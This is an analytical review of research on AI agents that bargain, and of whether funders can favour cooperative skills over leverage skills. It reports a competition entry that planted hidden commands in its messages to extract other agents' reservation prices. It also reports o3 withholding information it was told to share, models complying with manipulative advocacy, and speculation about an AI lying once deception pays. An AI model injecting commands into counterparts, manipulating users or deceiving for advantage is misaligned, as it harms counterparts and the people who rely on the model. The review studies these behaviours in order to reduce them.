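A good negotiator can be better at reaching agreements than at capturing surplus, or the reverse. GPT-4o-mini was bad at both. It agreed in only 52% of feasible cases and took 36% of the surplus when it did, and a simple rule that conceded a fixed 30% of the remaining distance each round outperformed it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents. The statistical agents gained the most, even though others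 frequently rejected their aggressive proposals.

### Changing the prompt or the settings

Two models differ in many skills, so comparing them cannot show which skill produced a result. Changing one model's instructions or settings is more informative.

Announced patience had the largest effect on how buyers and sellers split the surplus in Liang and Xu's study. Buyers got 71% of the surplus when they were the patient side and 40% when the seller was, while the total before delay costs stayed at about 95%. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental factors explained and 7% of the explained variation in efficiency, while capability accounted for 8% and 66%, respectively. However, all the factors together explained only 15% of the total variation in the split and 7% of the total variation in efficiency.

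An owner can also give its agent a patience level that differs from the owner's own. When a seller's real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt set it to 0.9. A seller can thus gain leverage by overstating its patience, without being any better able to wait. Buyers whose real factor was 0.9 sometimes earned more by understating it. GPT-5-mini's average payoff, for example, rose by 234 units at a setting of 0.7. The counterpart always received the announced figure as fact. If everyone knew that owners could choose any figure, counterparts would presumably trust the announcements less.

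Extra reasoning had nearly the opposite effect. When Liang and Xu gave GPT-5.2 more room to reason, talks became shorter and the surplus after delay costs rose, with no detectable change in the buyer's share. That looks like a skill that makes conflict cheaper. However, both sides had the extra reasoning, and the effect could differ if only one had it, as with the skill of ending failed talks quickly, discussed earlier.

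Liang and Xu also tested agents that could exchange only numbers. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible surplus captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The average split hardly changed, but individual models shifted in opposite directions. The buyers' share rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini, while the split moved towards the seller with two of Google's models. Talking therefore created a little value overall, and its effect on the split depended on the model.

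*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on negotiating style from a competition organised at MIT. Participants wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and every agent negotiated with every other. The first analysis covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the later one covers 182,812, with prompts from 286 people. The researchers scored each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests.

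In the first analysis, warm agents reached agreement more often. When the parties had several issues to trade off, warm agents also created more value and earned more points. But among talks that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points and had no advantage in creating value. Dominant agents earned more in the deals they reached, but those deals created less total value. The later version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* links warmth to better results on all the main measures and dominance to claiming value. It also finds that long conversations, which were typical of dominant agents, often ended in impasse.

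Warmth therefore resembles a skill that reduces the losses from conflict, and dominance one that adds leverage. In an invented example, two sides negotiate over 100 units and both get nothing if talks break down. A warm agent that gets 48 units per deal and reaches agreement 90% of the time averages about 43 units per negotiation. A dominant agent that gets 55 but reaches agreement only 75% of the time averages about 41. The warm agent's counterpart averages about 47, compared with 34 for the dominant agent's counterpart. The example shows how an agent can accept a smaller share of each deal and still get more overall, because it reaches agreement more often.

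The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because people chose what to write, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones in other ways. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak negotiator, as its results in the other studies show. In Project Deal, which used stronger models, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more, mostly because their owners had asked for higher prices to begin with.

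One competition entry, called Inject+Voss, hid commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. It then pushed back on any offer worse than what it had learned they would accept. It claimed more value than any other entry, but its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. This is the earlier case of an agent that learns a reservation price and offers just above it, except that this agent learned the price by hacking rather than through insight. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that what works against an AI agent differs from what works against a person.

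The entry with the best combined score used a prompt that instructed the agent to analyse its own goals and the other side's before negotiating, and to keep that analysis secret. It reached agreement in 81% of its talks and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. A single improvement can raise both, although the two can also vary separately.

### Knowing what the other side wants

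In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents used information they were given about the other side's priorities. Two copies of a Qwen model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four cases: neither agent received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or both did. Their scale runs from 0, a side's walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal.

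| Who knows the other's priorities | Talks that failed | Buyer's payoff in deals | Seller's payoff in deals | Total in deals | Total if failures count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Only the buyer | 12% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| Only the seller | 22% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| Both | 14% | 0.73 | 0.42 | 1.15 | 0.99 |

Knowledge slightly raised the total in completed deals, but informed sellers got less than uninformed ones, and buyers gained. The agents' written reasoning shows that they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly. Sellers then tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything comparable in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

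For these agents, understanding a counterpart created some value but gave the informed agent no leverage. However, the total falls when only the seller is informed and failed talks count as zero (last column). But the failure rates are noisy. With neither side informed, 13% of talks failed in the first experiment and 5% in a second. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 13% to 22% would require about 280 negotiations per case.

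Cosentino and colleagues also tried making each agent state what it would concede and what it wanted in return before every offer. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no closer to efficient. The agents could apparently state sensible trades but had trouble fitting them together over several turns.

TERMS-Bench found a similar gap between knowing and acting. Every model captured less value when the counterpart's messages contained genuine clues about its attitude than when they didn't. Giving some agents the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, including its reservation price, closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a near-optimal strategy.

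When Zhang and colleagues revealed the traits themselves, Opus 4.7 closed the whole gap, while GPT-4o-mini closed almost none of its own. Only the stronger model could therefore turn a known reservation price into a larger share. The agents in Cosentino and colleagues' study knew priorities instead, which fits the earlier argument that knowing priorities helps create value, while knowing reservation prices helps capture it. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't test that argument directly.

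Tests of weak models can also make real leverage look harmless. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in negotiations over the price of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, while two of the models typically settled at $225,000. The researchers then told the agents whether their alternatives were strong or weak and how much time pressure they faced. With information about the local market in the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. One could wrongly conclude that a good alternative adds no leverage, when the model just didn't use it.

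### Costless help and pressure to mislead

Some experiments measure how much agents cooperate when cooperating is easy. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of a model each had to complete tasks using information that other copies held. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told all of them to maximise the group's revenue. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would have allowed, o3-mini 50%, and OpenAI's more capable o3 only 17%.

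To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, which shows it could ask for information and complete tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 stayed at 15%. o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of its private notes, although the task offered nothing to bargain for. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did this.

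The decomposition is less convincing for o3-mini. The model also did badly when it had to answer automated requests, reaching only 17%, even though it answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs. Perhaps the larger number of requests confused it. The claim that capability doesn't predict cooperation rests on only eight models, too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

A small payment for each piece shared, worth 10% of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Explicitly telling o3 to send whatever others asked for raised its output by 83%. Both results suggest that o3 was able to share but tended not to, and that developers could change this tendency. The experiment also shows that a habit of seeking leverage can destroy value even when there is no leverage to gain.

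*Capability Is Not Propensity* presents its civic-advice test as a small version of the differential-progress question. The test measures whether cooperative behaviour stays strong relative to manipulative influence when a user applies pressure. Seven models wrote statements for one side in ten local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. The basic prompt called for strong but transparent advocacy. Another called for sharp framing, with few caveats and less room for the opposition's concerns.

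Under the second prompt, manipulation scores rose by 1.17 on a five-point scale, and scores for preserving dissent fell by 1.67. Another request was openly manipulative and asked the models to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed. Claude Haiku refused or redirected it every time, GPT-5.4 did so 70% of the time, and most of the open-weight models complied. A test that used only this request would have missed Haiku's drift under subtler pressure.

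Adding an instruction to consider everyone affected and redirect manipulative requests recovered part of the loss. GPT-5.4's manipulation score under subtle pressure fell from 2.1 to 1.3, and its dissent score rose from 3.2 to 4.4. This is modest evidence that developers can reduce a harmful tendency without making a model less helpful. However, another language model assigned the main scores, and the sample was only ten synthetic disputes. Nobody measured whether the more balanced statements were less persuasive, so the change may have put the side that asked for help at a disadvantage.

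The tests of cooperative skill were too easy to show much about whether some capabilities were improving faster than others. The Claude models scored at or near the maximum, so improvement would not have shown up. Also, no agents bargained with each other.

### What would count as evidence of separability

How much value AI models create in negotiation varies separately from how much they capture, so the two are distinct measures. This doesn't establish that developers can improve one without the other. To test that, researchers would need to train or prompt a single skill, keep the rest of the agent the same, and measure its effects on both against varied counterparts.

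Researchers could, for example, train one copy of a model to find trades such as swapping daytime for night-time computing, and another to estimate reservation prices. Each trained copy would bargain in both roles with the original model, with copies of itself, and with a range of unfamiliar negotiators, including liars and hard bargainers. The researchers would record the chance of conflict, the conflict payoffs and the split.

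If training a copy of the model on trades raised the combined total with most counterparts and left those counterparts no worse off, the effects would look separable. If the trained copy also began to bargain harder, the skills would be linked, at least for that model and training method. Researchers would then need to repeat the test with instructions to maximise profit, because an agent that could exploit its counterpart may not do so by default.

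Several studies include part of this design.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Did one side alone get it? | Counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Model version | Yes | Two models from one provider |
| Liang and Xu | Amount of reasoning | No | Copies of the same model |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Knowledge of priorities | Yes, and both sides in one case | Copies of the same model |
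| Zhang and colleagues | Knowledge of hidden traits | Yes | Six kinds of scripted counterpart |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | The whole prompt | Yes | All the other entries |

None of these studies trained one bargaining skill and then measured both effects. Cosentino and colleagues came closest, because they changed one thing, covered all four combinations and reported both sides' payoffs. But they supplied information rather than improving a skill, and every agent faced a copy of itself.

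These experiments also provide almost no evidence about the effects of making conflict milder. Liang and Xu, and Zhang and colleagues, set the payoff from failed talks at zero, and Cosentino and colleagues did not vary it as a treatment. The experiments therefore could not have detected the main benefit of safe Pareto improvements, or any tendency for milder conflict to encourage higher demands.

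Agreement is also so common in these settings that improvements are hard to detect. Talks failed in only 1.1% of Liang and Xu's main sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a skill that halved this rate, researchers would need more than 4,000 negotiations with the skill and as many without it. They would need fewer in harder settings, such as the earlier example in which only B knows whether its fallback is strong, or the game in which both agents can lock in a demand.

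Harder settings still need careful scoring. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-examined a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for a wide range of social situations. They estimated how well each entry handled situations that required cooperation. The top entries were more likely to score well in situations that didn't require it, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. The winner had used hard-coded behaviour for particular environments. A benchmark for skills that make conflict less damaging could also reward the wrong entries if it reported only one overall score.

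The newest models in these bargaining studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and developers have since released stronger ones. Liang and Xu expect broad patterns, such as the differences between providers, to last, but say the exact shares will need to be remeasured as models change. The finding that agents understand their counterparts without exploiting them seems especially likely to become outdated, because commercial developers have a strong incentive to make agents use that advantage.

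## Is favouring cost-cutting skills a coherent research strategy?

A funder who favours cost-cutting skills over leverage skills relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Researchers can sort skills into the two kinds in advance.
2. Research can advance cost-cutting skills without advancing leverage skills as much.
3. Cost-cutting skills would not arrive in time anyway.
4. Their earlier arrival would change outcomes.

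Each premise may hold for some skills and fail for others, so the argument can justify funding one project without justifying a whole programme.

### Differential technology development

The argument adapts *differential technology development*, the more general idea of reducing risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive. According to Wikipedia's *Differential technological development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002 and applied it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* explains that it draws support from Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless research effectively stops. If the conjecture is right, nobody can keep a dangerous technology away for ever, but people can still influence what comes before it. For example,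 Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Had they come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

One technology can make another less harmful in several ways. Safety technologies, such as the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, modify the risky technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, reduce the harm without changing how the risky technology works. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as when solar power replaces coal. A renegotiation step added to an agent's commitments resembles a safety technology, and a joint contract can substitute for locking in a demand.

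The comparison is imperfect because a seat belt doesn't make a car faster, whereas the ability to keep a contract may also help an agent carry out a threat. Researchers in cooperative AI often have to separate two uses of one ability, which is harder than developing one invention before another.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) say that the approach is practical only if people can anticipate a technology's effects and influence its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are "sometimes viable". The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but keeps this conclusion. The approach therefore gives funders a reason to look for suitable cooperative skills, but doesn't show that any exist.

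### Sorting skills in advance

Sandberg says a technology's risks are easiest to predict when they follow from its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Long before the first nuclear weapon was built, people could tell that such weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Some bargaining methods also have features that help predict their risks. A simulated conflict needs the consent of both sides, whereas an agent that locks in a hard demand gains only if the other side accepts less.

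But people have often badly misjudged what new technologies would do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military use for Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later drew on it to design the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks general-purpose technologies are especially hard to judge because they have many indirect effects, some good and some bad. Understanding others and making commitments are about as general as skills can be, which is why the earlier classification table had to attach a condition to each skill.

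Good evidence may also come too late. Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which the people a technology will affect seldom know about it when they could influence it most. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes a similar point about seat belts, whose importance might have been hard to predict before the first car accidents. The first serious commitment race between AI systems could provide excellent evidence about which skills are dangerous, but only after the agents had made their commitments.

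A funder can more easily judge specific methods than broad skills. "Theory of mind" doesn't clearly belong to either class, but a tool that finds trades from stated priorities and never estimates reservation prices might. The judgements also don't have to be perfect. Suppose half of the projects under consideration would each do 4 units of net good and the other half would each do 6 units of net harm. If the funder judges each project correctly 70% of the time and supports those it judges good, the average result is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 unit of net good per supported project. At 60% accuracy the average is zero, and at 50% it is 1 unit of net harm.

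It is unclear whether researchers could predict the effects of bargaining skills accurately enough to pass this test. A funder could find out by asking them for predictions before running the kind of experiment described earlier.

### Research that advances both kinds

Safe Pareto improvements best support the premise that research can advance one kind of skill more than the other. A method that leaves demands unchanged and makes breakdowns less harmful offers little help to an extortionist. Sandberg warns that differential development fails when people see the situation as zero-sum, but such a method should attract little opposition because every bargainer stands to gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that even a misaligned AI would have no clear incentive to sabotage research on these methods.

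Speeding up good research is also easier than holding back dangerous research. Sandberg finds that bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap and hard to monitor, when people have strong incentives to get it, and when many parties are involved. Leverage skills for AI agents seem to meet all these conditions, since a better negotiating prompt costs almost nothing to copy and is worth money to its owner. *Thinking Out Loud* quotes a similar warning from Sandbrink and colleagues that delaying a technology may be difficult unless a few coordinating actors lead progress on it.

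If ten groups independently discover a dangerous negotiating technique and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. Sandberg calls this the *unilateralist curse* and points out that it becomes a blessing for beneficial research. If each of ten funders has a 20% chance of supporting a good project, the chance that at least one supports it is 89%.

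The main difficulty is that research on cooperation can also improve skills that add leverage. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that competition between groups may be a valuable way to teach agents to cooperate, because it keeps giving them harder challenges. But agents that learn this way may also get better at coercion and competition. Even work on safe Pareto improvements carries a risk of spillovers. The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can research these methods, and plans to keep it private by default. If AI companies trained on it, their models might also improve at conceptual reasoning in general, which is dual-use.

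Partial progress on a useful skill may be worse than none. Clifton and colleagues note that small improvements in agents' abilities to make commitments and disclose information could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate some of its causes. For instance, more credible commitments might encourage agents to make more threats.

Suppose B can demand 20 units from a target and threaten to do damage if the target refuses. B would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat. Half of the targets would lose 50 units and the other half 25, and B can't tell them apart. The table shows what happens as B becomes more likely to carry out a threat after a refusal.

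| Chance that B carries out the threat | Targets that would pay | B's average gain from threatening | Average loss to both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | −3 | 0, because B makes no threats |
| 60% | Those that would lose 50 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 90% | All | 20 | 0 |

At 60%, threats have become profitable but don't convince every target. At 90%, the waste disappears, but every target hands over 20 units. A research programme that took agents from 30% to 60% and then ran out of money would have done harm by either measure.

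The premise allows some spillover, as long as leverage skills advance less than cost-cutting ones. In *Cooperative AI*, a personal post for beginners in the field, a staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that others are developing the field's dual-use skills anyway. They recommend that cooperative AI study these skills and steer their development instead of pushing each of them forward. If others are already developing the skills, a small spillover from safety research adds little to the danger. But those developers will also supply some of the cooperative benefits, which makes the research less necessary.

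### A better ratio or a larger net benefit

The goal of "advancing one kind more than the other" isn't enough for a funder to choose between projects. Suppose Project A would yield 10 units of benefit and 6 of harm, while Project B would yield 3 of benefit and 0.5 of harm. A funder that wants the greatest relative progress should choose Project B, because its ratio of benefit to harm is 6 to 1 instead of about 1.7 to 1. But Project A has the larger net benefit, 4 units instead of 2.5, so it is the better choice for a funder that wants to do the most good.

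The ratio alone is a poor goal. Maximising it would favour a project with 0.1 units of benefit and 0.01 of harm over both of these, although that project achieves almost nothing. The Cooperative AI Foundation avoids this result by asking for "significant progress" on cooperative capabilities as well as a favourable comparison with dual-use ones. It also considers a project's importance, its tractability and whether someone else is likely to do the work anyway.

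The ratio is still useful because it shows how far harm can exceed its estimate before a project does more harm than good. Project A reaches that point if its harms are 1.7 times as large as expected, and Project B only if they are six times as large. If both projects' harms are 27% larger than estimated, their net benefits are equal. The table compares the projects under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Net benefit of Project A | Net benefit of Project B |
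|---|---|---|
| The estimates are correct | 4 | 2.5 |
| Harms are twice as large as estimated | −2 | 2 |
| Others would produce 80% of Project A's effects anyway | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Project B costs half as much, so the funder can support two like it | 4 | 5 |

In the last three rows, the project with the better ratio also does more good. A funder aiming for net benefit could therefore still usually choose projects with good ratios, because harms are hard to estimate and companies already have reasons to pay for many projects like A. When the two aims conflict, it seems more sensible to follow net benefit and use the ratio as a safeguard against bad estimates.

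### Would advanced AI cooperate unaided?

If highly capable AI systems would avoid costly conflict on their own, research on cost-cutting skills would achieve little. Clifton and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Such systems could avoid conflict by letting their counterparts inspect copies of them, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. DiGiovanni and Clifton's result on conditional disclosure also suggests that they could avoid it.

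Research on conflict matters only if capable AI systems sometimes fight despite their cooperative skills, and if ordinary alignment research doesn't make it redundant.

Clifton and colleagues give several reasons to expect the first condition to hold. Early in the development of advanced AI, a system that spends time making itself transparent may fall behind its rivals. Systems may also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design successors. Disclosure could even have fundamental limits, for example if the only way to learn how willing a complex civilisation is to fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of it.

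The first two reasons concern a transition period, so they support work on the order in which skills arrive, but they don't show that mature AI systems would need help. Clashing commitments are a more lasting problem, since even full credibility and openness don't prevent them. Agents could agree to settle a clash by bargaining again at a higher level, but they might make incompatible commitments there too.

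Alignment may not be enough to prevent such clashes, because two AI systems can each serve their owners faithfully and still lock in incompatible demands. Clifton and colleagues suggest research on instructions for overseers about which kinds of reasoning to encourage or discourage when an AI is considering a commitment. The instructions would only have to prevent catastrophic early mistakes, not solve bargaining theory.

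It is harder to show that research on safe Pareto improvements is needed, although they are the clearest examples of cost-cutting methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AI systems will probably use them by default, but argues that this is not certain enough to rely on, since AI systems or people might accidentally rule them out. For instance, developers might forbid an AI from ever changing its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to protect itself from further threats. The Center thinks that an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available would avoid this with little added risk.

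Suppose a conflict would destroy 1,000 units of value, and agents are already 90% likely to use a method that prevents the loss. Research that raises this to 92% saves 20 units on average, and no research could save more than 100. If agents were only 50% likely to use the method, research could save up to 500. The Center's concession therefore limits the value of its programme, but the programme can still be worthwhile if the stakes are high and the research is cheap.

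Future AI systems might also do most of this research. In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. That was an informal impression, and developers have since released stronger models. The Center plans to delegate less urgent questions to AI assistants, but expects it will be hard to know when to trust their answers, because people can't quickly check conceptual arguments.

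Human research is therefore needed most now where a mistake could close off options before better AI assistants arrive. Warning about a training rule that developers will adopt this year is a better use of researchers' time than proving a theorem that AI systems could prove next year.

### What earlier arrival changes

Suppose a dangerous leverage skill will arrive in year 5 and a cost-cutting skill that makes it safe will arrive in year 8. If each year between them carries a 4% chance of a catastrophic conflict, the risk over the three years is 11.5%. Research that brings the cost-cutting skill forward by two years reduces the risk to 4%. If the same research also brings the leverage skill forward by one year, the risk is 7.8%. If it brings both skills forward by two years, the risk stays at 11.5% and any catastrophe comes sooner.

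Relative progress is a better guide here than in the choice between Projects A and B, because the danger depends on the gap between two dates. But changing the gap matters only as a way to reduce expected harm. If a funder could delay both skills equally, people might have more time to prepare in other ways, even though the gap would stay the same.

The benefit also depends on when the danger is greatest. If agents would make all their dangerous commitments in the first month after the leverage skill arrives, bringing the safeguard forward from year 8 to year 6 would achieve nothing, because it would have to arrive by year 5. A commitment race could well have this pattern, since the agents that commit fastest gain the most.

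Developing a skill early is not enough if nobody adopts it. Sandberg describes how the US military was slow to install the required locks on its nuclear weapons because many of its members resented them. It may even have set the codes to all zeros. AI companies might likewise leave out a bargaining safeguard if it slows their agents down or if customers never ask for it.

One argument for acting early comes from Sandberg, who notes that the first technology to arrive can set standards and attract so many users that later ones struggle to compete. A common protocol for negotiations between AI agents could have this effect. If the first widely used protocol lets agents renegotiate after a clash, later agents may support renegotiation to remain compatible. A first protocol that rewards the agent that commits fastest may be equally hard to replace.

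The right time to use some methods is still unknown, so "as early as possible" is not always good advice. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether an agent that moves second is less likely to get others to accept a safe Pareto improvement. It also worries that interventions to keep options open could delay commitments too much, including ones that would have supported such improvements.

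### The case for making everyone better at cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare overall, even after allowing for exclusion and coercion. If so, much of the work of sorting skills would be unnecessary, and a funder could support cooperative skills in general and concentrate on spreading them widely.

They give two theoretical reasons. First, they think better cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that widespread gains will often outweigh. Second, they argue that shared gains in coercion tend to cancel out, while shared gains in cooperation add up or even reinforce each other. They also cite the formation of organisms from cells, and of cities and states from tribes, as historical evidence that larger cooperative structures tend to outcompete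 smaller parasitic ones.

Secondary effects can be large. In the simulated price-fixing discussed earlier, customers lost more than the sellers gained. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the strength of their first reason depends on the social context, and call for research on it. The historical evidence is also limited, because the success of a large structure doesn't prove that its members became better off, and a state can outcompete its neighbours by conquering them. Dafoe and colleagues say that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions.

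Gains in coercive skill cancel only if the agents' skills grow in the same proportion. Suppose two equally skilled agents split 100 units in proportion to their bargaining skill. If both double their skill, each still gets 50. But if A's skill quadruples while B's only doubles, A gets about 67 and B about 33, so B loses about 17 units despite becoming more skilled.

Parties seem less likely to gain equally in leverage than in cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues observe that an agent has an interest in helping others become better cooperators. By the same reasoning, it has an interest in keeping its leverage skills to itself. Leverage skills may therefore spread the least evenly, especially if owners can pay for stronger models, even though their harms most need to cancel out.

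For destructive coercion, the cancelling argument holds only if deterrence works almost all the time. Suppose two agents together produce 100 units a year. New skills raise this to 110 but also let each agent threaten to destroy the other. If each failure of deterrence loses them 100 units, the skills are worth having as long as failures happen less than about once in ten years. If a failure instead ends production for the rest of a 50-year period, the chance of failure must stay below about 0.4% a year. Even without violence, the gains may not cancel, as the lock-in game showed.

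These tests don't refute the hypothesis, which concerns cooperative competence as a whole and not just coercion. If each agent gains 20 units from better trades and loses 3 from more frequent clashes, wider competence still leaves them better off. The hypothesis is most plausible when everyone gains similar skills, threats do little damage and the agreements harm few outsiders. Those conditions also suggest that a funder should help spread a dual-use skill evenly if it will arrive anyway.

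### Coherent, feasible and best

A research strategy is *coherent* if its aims don't contradict each other and it tells a funder how to choose. Favouring cost-cutting skills meets both conditions once the funder decides whose welfare counts, who will probably hold each skill, and whether to maximise the ratio or the net benefit. Most skills are mixed, but that doesn't make the strategy incoherent, just as nutritionists can recommend a diet even though almost every food is good for some people and bad for others.

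*Feasibility* is more demanding, because researchers must be able to identify suitable projects and control their side effects. The case is fairly good for narrow methods such as simulated conflict and renegotiation, but weak for broad skills such as understanding other agents. The experiments described earlier haven't yet shown that developers can train such a broad skill without also training agents to take a larger share.

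Whether the strategy is the *best* one depends on what else the same money could fund. The main alternatives are changing how agents tend to use their skills and changing the rules governing that use.

#### Shaping propensities

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists research on cooperative propensities as a high priority. Such work could reduce conflict without making agents more powerful. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each gets 20 if they fail to agree. If both will accept anything above 20, they can agree on any split that gives A between 20 and 80. Now suppose each agent is spiteful, and values its own units minus half of the other's. Each will refuse any share below 40, so the range shrinks to between 40 and 60. If each subtracts all of the other's units instead of half, only an even split remains.

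A narrower range makes talks more likely to fail when the agents misjudge each other. Removing the spite would widen the range again without giving either agent a new skill.

Clifton and colleagues suggest that developers check for training environments that reward spite. Suppose an agent can give up 2 points to make its opponent lose 6. A developer that selects agents by their own scores will discourage this, since it lowers the agent's score by 2. A developer that selects whichever agent finishes furthest ahead will encourage it, because the agent's lead grows by 4. Changing the selection rule takes little effort and seems unlikely to teach agents anything dangerous.

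Propensities also have weaknesses. An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, so the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that people would deploy it in most real settings. It wants agents that achieve mutual benefits even when others try to exploit them, which requires some of the same skills in recognising lies and resisting threats. The Foundation also wants to know whether good propensities survive further training. If an owner retrains an agent to maximise profit, the training might remove its restraint but keep its negotiating skill, because only the skill increases profit.

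The line between the two approaches isn't always clear. A commenter on *Cooperative AI* describes character traits that lie between skills and values, such as being good at building trust, and suggests that an AI trained to be the best at building trust probably can't also be the best at lying. If this is right, some cooperative traits would have a built-in limit on misuse. But a very capable system might escape the trade-off by behaving honestly until a lie was worth more to it than its reputation.

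#### Building institutions

Institutions can change a skill's effect without changing the agent. For example, a marketplace that offered every agent a quick exit from failed talks would turn a source of leverage into a shared benefit. It could also check factual claims, or hold payments in escrow until both sides had kept their promises.

Such rules work best where agents depend on something a regulator can control. Sandberg cites a 2006 US law that stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, rather than banning online gambling itself. People could still get around the law, but it prevented the growth of a market aimed at Americans. A similar rule could deny payment services to AI agents that enforce threats. It would do little about agents that trade with each other directly or that act for governments.

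Institutions can also fail in ways that better skills would not. Dafoe and colleagues warn that research on designing institutions could help someone promote obedience or manipulate an institution for narrow interests. Whoever runs the marketplace would have leverage over everyone in it. Designing rules for agents also requires much of the knowledge that research on bargaining skills provides, such as knowing when milder conflict leads agents to demand more.

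A funder therefore has reason to support some work of each kind. Research on narrow cost-cutting methods looks most valuable where few others are doing it and early mistakes could rule the methods out. Where companies will build a general skill anyway, the money would probably do more good spent on removing training incentives for spite, or on rules that give both sides of a negotiation the same tools.
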